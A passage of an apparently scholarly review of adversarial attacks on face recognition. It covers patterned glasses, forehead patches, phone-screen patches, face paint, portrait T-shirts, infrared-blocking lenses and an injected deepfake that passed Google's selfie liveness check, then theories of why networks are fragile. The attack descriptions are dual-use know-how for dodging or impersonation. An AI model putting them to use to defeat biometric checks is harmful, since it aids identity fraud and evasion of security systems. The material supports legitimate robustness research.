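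In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, the same group trained a second network to design the frames, using real glasses as examples (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019). Impersonation succeeded about 70% of the time on average, against 31% for earlier methods, and the new frames could also work under changes in lighting. The 2016 paper had called its frames inconspicuous without testing this, and participants in the 2019 study could tell the older patterns from those of real glasses. This finding weakens the original claim, although a pattern can look unlike a real design without making a guard suspicious.

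### Infrared cameras and embeddings

Many face logins use near-infrared light, just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum, because it works in the dark and varies little with room lighting. Near-infrared images have one channel instead of three and differ less from each other, so researchers had reason to expect them to be harder to attack. Cohen and Sharif tested this in *Accessorize in the Dark* (2023) with printed grey patterns on glasses.

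Their systems compared the embedding of a near-infrared picture with those of a gallery of ordinary photographs and returned the person with the highest cosine similarity. Three wearers sat in a dark room lit by infrared lamps, and the researchers took ten pictures for each combination of wearer, model and goal. Across six models, dodging succeeded in 93% to 100% of pictures and impersonation in 37% to 100%. The lowest impersonation rate came from a network that its developers had trained to resist patches. On that network, impersonation succeeded in all ten pictures for one wearer, one of ten for another and none for the third.

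Printed glasses also moved embeddings towards a chosen person in these tests, which partly resolves the doubt about fixed-class networks. But the systems had no threshold for accepting a match, so an impersonator's embedding only had to be closer to the target's than to anyone else's in the gallery. The study tested research networks rather than commercial login systems such as Apple's Face ID.

The physical results are too noisy for fine comparisons. In tests on image files, which used many more pictures, the success rate of impersonation against one network rose slightly as the gallery shrank, from 91% with the full gallery to 95% with 100 people and 99% with ten. With printed glasses, the success rates for the same gallery sizes were 97%, 67% and 77%. The drop comes almost entirely from two unlucky pairings, one that failed in all ten pictures and one that failed in seven.

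Printing weakened transferred attacks more than white-box ones. In image files, dodging patterns computed on the network LightCNN always fooled a later version of it. When printed on glasses, they fooled the later version in 43% of pictures and LightCNN itself in 93%. No printed impersonation transferred between the LightCNN family and ResNeSt, a network with a different design. An attacker who wears a pattern computed on a substitute network therefore faces error from the substitute as well as from the printer and camera.

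### A patch for an unseen network

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, report much better transfer, but only for dodging. They designed a grey forehead patch meant to work on any wearer. Their program started from a blank patch and added soft blobs one by one, each time keeping the blob that most reduced the similarity between the patched face and a clean photograph of the same person. It needed about 10,000 similarity scores from an ArcFace model, but no access to the model's parameters.

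The researchers then tested the patch on two networks that they had not used to design it. They also tested two unoptimised patches, a grey rectangle and a piece of another person's forehead. The table gives the share of LFW image pairs that fell below the match threshold when the patches were added digitally.

| Network | Grey rectangle | Another person's forehead | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
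| ArcFace, used to design the patch | 2.3% | 5.7% | 80.7% |
| FaceNet | 15.9% | 68.2% | 86.4% |
| SphereFace | 29.4% | 58.1% | 98.9% |

On ArcFace, nearly all the effect came from the computed pattern. On FaceNet, a stranger's forehead alone caused failure in about two thirds of cases, and the computed pattern raised that rate by 18 percentage points. The high transfer rate to FaceNet therefore mostly shows that this older network depends heavily on the forehead, or performs poorly when something covers it.

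In the physical test, ten people wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera and moving their heads naturally, both indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. Outdoor light made little difference. Nobody wore a patch without the computed pattern for comparison, and covering the forehead probably accounts for much of FaceNet's error rate. The per-frame rates also overstate the patch's protection, because a surveillance system that sees someone in hundreds of frames may need only a few correct identifications to raise an alert. ArcFace still identified the wearers correctly in about a third of frames.

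### A phone screen and a commercial camera

In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues describe a patch that the user displays on a phone held near their mouth. They call this a digital-physical attack because the camera films a real object, but no printer distorts the colours. They computed the patches on ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace and tested them on a commercial face recognition camera whose network they did not know. Five volunteers each tried five personal patches five times, for a total of 125 trials per method.

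The camera failed to identify the volunteer correctly in 48% of trials with the basic version and in 56% with a version that kept colours smooth. Three earlier attacks, shown on the same phone, caused failures in 24% to 28% of trials. The researchers had expected smoothness to matter less on a screen, but the smooth version succeeded in ten more trials than the basic one. With only five volunteers, that difference may be due to chance.

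The camera still detected a face during the attack, with higher average confidence than under the earlier methods, so the failure was in the matcher rather than the detector. Leonenkova and colleagues state that a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not have this effect, though they give no rates. A phone held briefly to the mouth is easy to explain in public. But the demonstrated attack stops an enrolled user from getting through a door, which that user would seldom want. It would be more useful against a camera that searches for people, which the study did not test.

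### Face paint and the gap between simulation and reality

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a pattern designed to be simple enough for anyone to copy by hand. It consists of stripes or chevrons, and a computer adjusts only their colours, widths and angle. With so few adjustable values, small painting errors matter little. The same pattern is meant to work on every face and against networks that the wearer knows nothing about.

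The study compares simulated and real paint. In the simulation, an image generator painted the patterns onto 92 photographs, and ten networks then tried to match the painted faces to other pictures of the same people. With the most effective chevron pattern, average accuracy fell to 26%. The researchers then painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs in several poses and at two distances. Average accuracy was 99.5% without paint, 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the most effective chevron. About a quarter of the drop with the chevron therefore came from wearing paint at all.

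Real faces were harder to hide partly because the researchers photographed each volunteer on a single day in consistent light, so the similarity between two photographs of the same person started high. The paint clearly lowered this similarity, but often not enough to cross the threshold. Results also differed greatly between networks. Accuracy fell to 49% and 55% on two versions of FaceNet, while the three transformers and the largest convolutional network stayed above 90%.

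Several volunteers reported that they could not unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing the face paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that this is because phones use a stricter threshold, which would make dodging easier. This is plausible, but the reports are anecdotal. Face ID also relies on infrared light, in which paint can look different, and the researchers computed the patterns for ordinary colour pictures.

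The ranking of the patterns carried over from simulation to real faces, so simulated tests can help researchers choose which designs to try, but they are a poor guide to how often a design will work. Wei and colleagues report that the field still has no standard physical benchmark covering video from several angles, different sensors and liveness checks. Without one, a success rate of 56% on a phone screen cannot be compared with one of 72% on a forehead patch.

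### Disguises and false faces

Ordinary sunglasses can also make a system fail, even though they carry no computed pattern. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) found that they reduce the accuracy of gallery searches about as much as shrinking the picture to 37 by 37 pixels. Adding sunglasses to the gallery photographs as well recovered more than a third of the accuracy ArcFace had lost. Sunglasses are a disguise. They hide part of the face, so the matcher fails for lack of information. An adversarial artefact gives the matcher misleading information, and may do so while most of the face remains visible.

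A mask or photograph of the target, by contrast, works because it looks like the target to people as well as to the network. It is the standard example of a presentation attack, in which someone shows a false or altered face to a real camera. The international standard uses the term more broadly, for any presentation made with the "goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system", which includes wearing patterned glasses, or sunglasses to avoid recognition. The categories overlap because "presentation attack" and "injection attack" describe how the false picture enters the system, through the camera or directly into the software, while "adversarial artefact" and "disguise" describe why an object causes an error.

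Some objects are both adversarial artefacts and false faces, even under the narrower usage. Wei and colleagues describe one such object, AT3D, a 3D-printed mask with a computed shape and texture. It changed the matcher's decision and also passed four commercial services' liveness checks, which test whether a real person is present.

### The T-shirt with a face on it

*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, by Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026), examines attacks in which someone wears a T-shirt printed with an ordinary portrait of the target and hides their own face, for instance at an automatic border gate. A jacket can conceal the shirt until the last moment, so the shirt is less risky to carry than a paper photograph.

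The pictures come from an earlier study, *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022), which printed 100 synthetic faces on shirts and took 1,608 pictures of eight people wearing them in eight poses. Three common face detectors found the printed face in more than 99% of the pictures on average. They usually found the wearer's real face too, even behind a medical mask. When wearers covered their faces with their hands, the detectors found the real face in only 8% of cases, so the printed face was usually the only candidate. Two recognition systems then accepted about 99% of the attacks when the attacker knew which reference photograph the system would use.

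The detector found a picture of a face, as its developers intended, and the matcher worked correctly because the printed face resembled the reference. Ibsen and colleagues note that, in earlier work on printed photographs and replayed video, better recognition systems tended to be easier to fool in this way. The failure was in the liveness check, which should have established whether the face belonged to the person standing there. The best of five such checks in the 2022 study had an equal error rate of about 12.5%, meaning that at one setting it missed that share of attacks and rejected the same share of genuine users. Ibsen and colleagues separated all the attacks from the genuine pictures by checking the position of the face on the body.

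Other T-shirts carry computed patterns. In an experiment that Ibsen and colleagues cite, one such adversarial pattern hid its wearer in 57% of cases from YOLOv2, a program that detects people but does not recognise faces. The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* tested similar clothes against a popular home security camera, again without involving face recognition. Garments from two sellers let the reviewer walk past without triggering the alert for a human, but a second program, which looks for body poses, still detected her.

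### Glasses that block infrared light

Some companies sell glasses as protection against face recognition. PetaPixel's *These ‘Anti-Facial Recognition’ Glasses Block Surveillance Cameras* reports that one company, Solir Optics, says its lenses interfere with technology that security cameras use in places such as casinos and supermarkets. The lenses block infrared light, so they can only affect cameras that use it.

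Independent tests confirm that anti-facial-recognition glasses can stop a face login. 404 Media's *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age* tested lenses with a coating that reflects infrared. The wearer could not unlock an iPhone, and their eyes appeared black in infrared photographs. The Mozilla Foundation got the same result with another brand, Reflectacles, on an iPhone and a Windows computer.

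The evidence on ordinary cameras is thinner. 404 Media judged that someone could probably still match a normal daylight photograph of the wearer. The Mozilla Foundation found that a security camera still detected a person wearing Reflectacles, but the camera was only detecting people, not identifying them. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Blocking Glasses* (2026) reports that such glasses did no better than cheap sunglasses against five video systems. CaraComp sells face recognition software and so has an interest in that result, but the result is to be expected, because a lens that lets visible light through leaves the eyes visible to a camera that uses visible light. The glasses may still have some effect, since sunglasses lower accuracy in gallery searches.

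These glasses are a disguise that works on one kind of sensor. They hide the eyes from the infrared camera, so the login rejects the face. The printed frames of Cohen and Sharif also worked in infrared, but the camera recorded them accurately and the error occurred in the matcher. Of the two, only the printed frames could make the system accept one person as another.

### Synthetic faces in Google's selfie check

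On 23 July 2026, Google introduced a selfie video as a way to recover an account. The user records a short video while following instructions to move their head, and Google keeps it for later comparison. According to Biometric Update's *Reality Defender red team enrolls fake faces in Google’s biometric account protection*, Google says the feature includes active liveness detection and protection against deepfakes.

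Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, tested Google's selfie video sign-in on its own account soon after the feature launched. An employee followed the instructions live while commercial software replaced their face with a synthetic one. The browser received the altered video as if it came from the camera. In Khambholia's *Red-teaming Google’s new selfie video sign-in proves liveness is not enough*, the company reports that Google accepted the synthetic face in both attempts.

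This case is harder to classify than a recorded fake, because a real person stood in front of a real camera and made the right movements. It is still an injection attack, because another program altered the video between the camera and Google's software. The main failure was that the software accepted this altered stream. The liveness check correctly detected that someone was responding in real time, but it did not establish that the face in the video was theirs. Unlike printed glasses and T-shirts, an injected face does not have to pass through a lens, and Notebookcheck reports that the usual certification schemes test only attacks made in front of the camera.

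The test did not use the matcher, because a new enrolment has no earlier face to compare with. It was therefore neither dodging nor impersonation, and nobody broke into an account. Khambholia states that two attempts on one computer do not give a general success rate. The company did not test whether a different person could later recover the account with the same synthetic face.

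## Why such small changes work

Researchers have three main explanations for why changes of one or two grey levels can reverse a network's decision. In the linear account, thousands of tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. In the feature account, networks rely on faint patterns that predict the right answer but that an attacker can reverse. In the superposition account, networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and an attacker can use one to disturb another. The three are compatible, and each has experimental support, but nearly all of the experiments used artificial data or pictures of objects, animals or digits rather than faces.

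### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the linear account. A linear score multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. For such a score, the fast gradient sign method is the best possible attack. With a budget of ε per value, it aligns each change with the sign of the weight and raises the score by

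ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has n = 37,632 values. Suppose the weights are random and have length one, meaning that their squares add up to one. A typical weight is then about 1/√n, or 1/194, and the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, is about 0.80 of that. Adding up 37,632 such weights gives

37,632 × 0.80 / 194 ≈ 155

An aligned change of one grey level therefore moves the score by about 155. If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by one level, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by 1, the length of the weights. The ratio between the effects of the aligned change and the random noise, here about 155, grows with the square root of the number of values, so it is only about 44 for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

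Whether 155 is a lot depends on how much the score varies between ordinary photographs. If each pixel value varies with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, a score with random weights also varies by about 50. The aligned change, which nobody would see, moves the score by about three times as much. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the same argument with straight-line distances. When a picture has many values, the change needed to flip the decision of a linear classifier with random weights is likely to be small compared with the picture.

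If this account is right, a single step along the gradient should achieve most of what an attacker wants. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with the fast gradient sign method. On handwritten digits, they allowed each pixel to change by a quarter of the range from black to white, which is visible but leaves the digits readable. The error rate of a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A nonlinear network that recognises all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures. Training that network with random noise of the same size barely helped, as expected if noise almost never lines up with the weights.

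In the RobFR face recognition benchmark, using 20 attack steps instead of one reduced the change needed to dodge its ArcFace model by less than a quarter, so the distance between embeddings must be fairly close to linear over such a small range.

A score's fragility depends on how far an attacker can move it compared with how much it varies naturally, not just on the number of pixels. Average brightness also uses all 37,632 values, but changing every value by one grey level moves the average by only one level, while the averages of different photographs may differ by dozens. The linear account doesn't explain why training would produce scores that naturally vary so little.

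Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) raise two further objections in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Some successful attacks work where the network is not close to linear, and less linear networks have not proved more robust. Their results also show that the same network design, on pictures of the same size, can be fragile or fairly robust depending on its training. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck", and a perturbation budget equivalent to about 2.3 grey levels per value in the scaled ℓ2 norm. An ordinary network correctly classified 95.3% of unaltered pictures and none of the attacked ones. With adversarial training, which uses perturbed examples recomputed against the network as it learns, the figures were 90.8% and 70.9%.

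### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks are fragile because training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

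E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

where E stands for the average over the data. A useful feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, with γ > 0, if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every picture:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature has an average agreement with the label of at least some ρ clearly above zero, but the worst allowed changes to the input make that average negative. Such a feature is not necessarily spurious, because it can come from the object itself and still be easy to reverse.

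In the worked example, the score with random weights has a standard deviation of 1 after scaling, and an attacker with a budget of one grey level can shift it by 155/50, or about 3.1. Because of the scaling, no feature can be more than 1-useful, so the worst-case average is at most 1 − 3.1 = −2.1. The score therefore can't be robustly useful at this budget, however well it predicts the label. If the average brightness of photographs has a standard deviation of 25 levels, the same attacker can shift a brightness feature by only 0.04, so one that was 0.5-useful would still be 0.46-robustly useful.

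Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of feature. Ilyas and colleagues show the consequence in a mathematical model with two classes of data that have the same bell-shaped spread. The best classifier for unaltered data is most sensitive in directions where the data vary little, because even a small difference there is informative. If the limit on an attacker's pixel changes is the same in every direction, a small change is enough to cross that difference. For a fixed total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction.

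They also tested whether a network would be more robust if non-robust features were removed from its training pictures. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both almost identically. The adjusted picture should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. A new network trained normally on these pictures correctly classified 85.4% of unaltered test pictures, and 21.9% of attacked ones at the budget of 2.3 grey levels. At half that budget, it correctly classified 48.2% of attacked pictures, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original pictures.

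The training method was the same, so the gain came from the data. The new network was still well behind the adversarially trained one, which classified 82.5% correctly at the smaller budget.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the patterns that an attack adds to a picture are useful by themselves. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they then chose a wrong target class, computed a small perturbation that made the network assign the picture to that class, and changed the label to match. A cat with an invisible perturbation towards "deer" became a training example of a deer. The whole training set looked mislabelled to a person.

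They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels. They repeated the experiment on nine groups of animals from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The table shows the share of test pictures that the new network classified correctly.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
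| Perturbed and relabelled, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, always the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network's training data contained no correctly labelled cats, except by chance in the random version, yet it classified many real cats correctly. Only the perturbations consistently linked the pictures to the correct meaning of their labels, so they must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class.

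The two versions differ in what else the new network could learn from. When targets are random, the visible content starts out unrelated to the new label, but a perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the target class, and a network might learn from that feature instead of from non-robust ones. When targets follow the list, every cat is labeled "deer", so a network that learned from visible content would classify a real cat as a deer. The 43.7% figure is lower but is better evidence, because learning from visible content could only have reduced it.

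Ilyas and colleagues found that the new network gave 16.2% of the test pictures the label that their visible content would have suggested, and 43.7% the correct label. When they computed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed, with 65.5% following the visible content and 5.8% correct. The feature account predicts this reversal, because adding non-robust features does not help an attack on a network that ignores them.

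The account would also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data, a perturbation that reverses those features will mislead both. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, the designs that learned most from the pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks. This pattern fits the account, though five designs is a small sample.

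### Adversarial examples that carry no features

In a published discussion of the paper, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that a new network cannot learn from. A standard attack follows the gradient towards the target class, so it may add patterns that are typical of that class. For example, it might turn a picture of a dog slightly blue to make it resemble an aeroplane in the sky. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and required each perturbation to fool the network under attack while the ten others still gave the correct answer:

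minimise loss(f, x′, target class) + average loss(other networks, x′, true class)

Here f is the network under attack and x′ is the altered picture. The second term penalises any pattern that would also lead other networks to predict the target class. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, always using the next class in the list as the target. The first two columns of figures below show how often the attack produced the target class in the original network and in a freshly trained one. The last two show how a network trained on the relabelled pictures classified ordinary pictures.

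| Attack and budget | Fools original network | Fools fresh network | Correct class | Class suggested by visible content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network almost every time but rarely fooled a fresh one, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about the target class. They exploited peculiarities of a single network, which Nakkiran calls bugs.

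A second example shows that fragility can arise even when the data contain only robust features. The task is to tell all-white pictures from all-black ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the pictures mislabelled. A simple rule based on brightness withstands changes of almost half the range from black to white. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change equivalent to about one grey level then changed its classification of almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

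Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing bugs would therefore not remove the problem. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer to other models, and that training on them does not teach a model to classify ordinary images, which supports the link between transfer and shared features.

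The reply is convincing on both points. Its claim that networks learn more from the perturbations than from the visible content is less convincing. That claim rests on the original experiment, where the figures were 43.7% and 16.2% respectively, but Nakkiran's repeat with a standard ℓ∞ attack gave the opposite result, 23.7% against 40.4%. The perturbation budgets and networks differed, so how strongly a network favours non-robust features seems to depend on such details.

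Nakkiran also objects to the definition of non-robust features, because every dataset contains such features by that definition. Any robust feature has a counterpart with the same values on real pictures but different values on slightly altered versions of them. The formal definition therefore can't distinguish a faint pattern in the data from a flaw in one network, but the relabelling experiment can, because a second network can't learn anything from a flaw in the first.

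The distinction matters to an attacker mainly when they cannot inspect the target network. A black-box attacker who relies on transfer needs a weakness that the substitute and the target share, while a white-box attacker can use a flaw that exists only in the target.

### More features than dimensions

Neither of these accounts describes how a network stores its features. Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat a feature as a direction in a layer's activity, much as an embedding is a direction on the sphere. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If the network represents more features than that and can still read them back approximately, the features are in superposition. Some of their directions must overlap, so activating one feature also changes the reading of others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability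 from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature j as

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. On ordinary pictures most features are absent, so the sum stays small. An attacker can make it large by activating many features slightly. Suppose 50 features overlap with a target feature by 0.1 each, and the attacker can change every feature by at most 0.1. Raising the target feature directly adds 0.1 to its reading. Raising the 50 others adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, or five times as much. As in the linear account, many small contributions add up, but here the overlaps determine which changes are worth making.

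Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task in which each input value is evidence for one class and the class with the most evidence is correct. This rule let them distinguish a real error from a change that altered the correct class. When they forced the data through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, the perturbations found by a standard attack closely matched those calculated from the overlaps, with an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

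Results on the same task suggest why an attack on one network can also work on another. When the input values were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and attacks transferred between them in 5% of cases. When the values were strongly correlated, the networks arranged the classes almost identically, and the rate rose to 98%.

The evidence is weaker for real pictures. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 and three other image collections, with a narrow layer before the final one. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted which other classes an attack would disturb well when the narrow layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the transformers' resistance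 to attack stayed low and roughly constant across these widths. Since widening the layer removed most of the overlap between classes, overlap in that layer cannot be the main reason the transformers were fragile. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition might even be the primary cause. They used small toy networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them. When the features are rarely present, such a network stores more of them, because they seldom interfere with each other. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks with features of varying rarity and found that vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for one dip where the networks stored features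 in pairs of opposite directions. When they repeated the training with adversarial examples, the networks became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a full-sized network, so they compared ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained to different levels of robustness. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active units out of many. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Attacked pictures also activated more autoencoder units. In the last layer they examined, the average number of active units rose from 126 to 351 under an iterated attack, but only to 128 under a one-step attack.

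These measurements are indirect. Robust training could make a layer easier to rebuild for reasons other than reduced superposition, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested those alternatives. They also cite a conflicting result from *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which instead estimated the number of features from how evenly activity spreads over the autoencoder's units. By that measure, the number can rise as a network becomes more robust, apparently when the task is simple relative to the network's size. The toy experiments are good evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability, but they don't support the title's stronger claim about adversarial examples in general.

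### How far the feature and superposition accounts agree

Elimadi (2026) connects the two accounts in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* and proposes that adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. The experiments used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 numbers. At four levels of rarity, the adversarially trained networks discarded more features than the ordinary ones, and the discarded features tended to be those that interfered most with others.

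To test whether these were the non-robust features, Elimadi built data with 100 features whose robustness was known in advance. Thirty were strong (multiplied by 6) and counted as robust, and 70 were weak (multiplied by 0.2) and counted as non-robust. At all four levels, the adversarially trained network discarded exactly the 70 weak features. At the two levels where features were rarest, the ordinary network kept all 100, so adversarial training, not a lack of room, removed the weak features there.

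The design nearly guaranteed this result. The attack could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's length, roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take. An attacker could therefore easily overwhelm any weak feature, and the network lost little by ignoring it. Non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues define them, predict a label, but the weak features here did not, because the task was to reconstruct the input. Elimadi acknowledges that the setup only approximates the original idea. The four levels of rarity also come from the range in which the effect appears. When features were more common, both kinds of network discarded most of them, and when they were very rare, both kept them all.

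Gorton and Lewis observed that robust networks have less superposition. If Elimadi's explanation is right, this would happen even if superposition had no effect on robustness, because robust networks keep fewer features. Their evidence that superposition causes vulnerability would then rest on the toy networks in which they varied how rare the features were.

The accounts still disagree about where fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues argue that whether a feature is robust depends on the data and how large a change the attacker can make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether the network stores it perpendicular to the directions that matter for the decision or overlapping with them. In their artificial task, giving the layer more dimensions removed the vulnerability without any change to the data,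 which supports their account.

The experiment with robust training pictures doesn't settle the disagreement, because pictures with fewer useful patterns also give a network fewer features to store. The relabelling experiment doesn't settle it either. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack activates overlapping combinations of useful features and that a new network could learn from them, but they did not test this. The two accounts therefore fit together in toy networks with features chosen for the purpose, but the connection remains a hypothesis for networks trained on photographs.

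### From object classes to strangers' faces

None of these experiments on non-robust features or superposition used a face recognition network. Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and animal photographs, and Nakkiran used CIFAR-10. Gorton and Lewis used artificial data and ImageNet, Elimadi used only artificial data, and Stevinson and colleagues used artificial data and four collections of everyday objects and animals. The worked example of the linear account applies directly to a face crop, because it depends only on the number of pixel values. The other two accounts need some adaptation.

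Unlike a CIFAR-10 network, which classifies the same ten classes in training and in use, a face network is used on people who were not in its training data. A faint pattern that marks one person in the training data is therefore useless afterwards, and only patterns that help to tell people apart in general can be useful. The definitions still apply if f compares two photographs, y is +1 when they show the same person and −1 when they do not, and the attacker changes only one of the photographs. An undefended network's similarity score is then a useful, non-robust feature at a budget of a few grey levels, since attacks can reverse most of its decisions. As Nakkiran's objection implies, this does not show whether the weakness lies in faces or in the network.

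In Li and Shao's tests, impersonation attacks transferred between four face networks in 24% to 81% of cases, whereas Nakkiran's perturbations without features transferred in about 1%. Standard attacks on faces therefore seem to exploit something that the networks share. This could be faint patterns that distinguish people in general, but similar designs and training data could also produce similar flaws.

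The training method may matter too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained without labels, for instance by reconstructing hidden parts of a picture. They conclude that these features are shortcuts tied to one way of training rather than generally useful patterns. Face networks such as ArcFace train on labels, so the finding doesn't rule out non-robust features in them, but it suggests that a different training method could change which features a network relies on. That would fit the poor transfer between FaceNet and networks trained with a margin, although FaceNet's different design could also explain it.

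Superposition looks plausible in face networks because training fits many people into few dimensions. ArcFace's final training layer represented 85,000 people in 512 dimensions, or about 166 people per dimension, while the narrowest layer that Stevinson and colleagues tested had five classes per dimension. But ArcFace's final layer is removed after training, so attackers don't exploit overlap between the people in the training data. Overlap between the traits that the network uses to describe any face could have a similar effect, but measuring it would require knowing what those traits are.

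The relabelling experiment would also need changes to work on faces. On CIFAR-10, relabelling by a fixed rule made the visible content misleading. In face recognition the same rule would leave the visible content fully useful, because the names don't matter. If every altered photograph of Anna were labelled Ben, and every altered photograph of Ben were labelled Carla, each person's photographs would still share one name, and the network could learn to recognise people without using the perturbations. A version for faces would have to choose the target person at random for each photograph, which brings back the risk that perturbations strengthen robust features of the target. The experiment would then test whether the network could match photographs of strangers more often than chance.

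## What counts as a causal feature of a face

A pattern that helps a network recognise someone can come from the face itself or from something that appears with it, such as the wall behind the person's desk. The definition of a non-robust feature does not distinguish between the two. Some researchers call patterns from the face itself causal features, and expect networks that rely on them to resist attack better. Testing this requires a fixed definition of "causal", and the literature uses at least three.

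### A causal graph of a photograph

A causal graph joins variables with arrows that run from causes to effects. A small one for face photographs looks like this:

identity → facial structure → image

pose, light, background, age, styling, camera → image

circumstances of collection → identity, pose, light, background, age, styling, camera

"Identity" means which person the picture shows, and "styling" covers hair, make-up, spectacles and clothes. The first two lines describe how a picture comes about. *Improving Facial Analysis and Performance Driven Animation through Disentangling Identity and Expression* (2015) uses a smaller graph of the same kind, with an identity variable that stays the same in all pictures of a person and an expression variable that changes between pictures. The third line describes how a dataset comes about. For example, a photographer who covers one actor's film premieres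 determines both who appears in the pictures and which lights, clothes and camera go with that face.

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, give the standard formal version. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and some independent noise, so that

image = g(structure, pose, light, background, age, styling, camera, noise)

An intervention replaces one of these functions, usually with a fixed value, and leaves the others unchanged. For example, asking everybody to stand in front of the same grey wall is an intervention on the background.

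Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs each of Anna and Ben. Anna stands in front of a grey wall in 90 of hers, and Ben in 10 of his. Of the 100 pictures with a grey wall, 90 show Anna, so a network that learned "grey wall means Anna" would be right 90% of the time. If a photographer then takes equal numbers of new pictures of both people in front of the grey wall, only half of them show Anna. Causal statistics writes the difference as

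P(Anna | wall is grey) = 0.9, but P(Anna | do(wall is grey)) = 0.5

where "do" marks an intervention. The wall predicted identity only because the circumstances of collection affected both. A common cause of this kind is a confounder.

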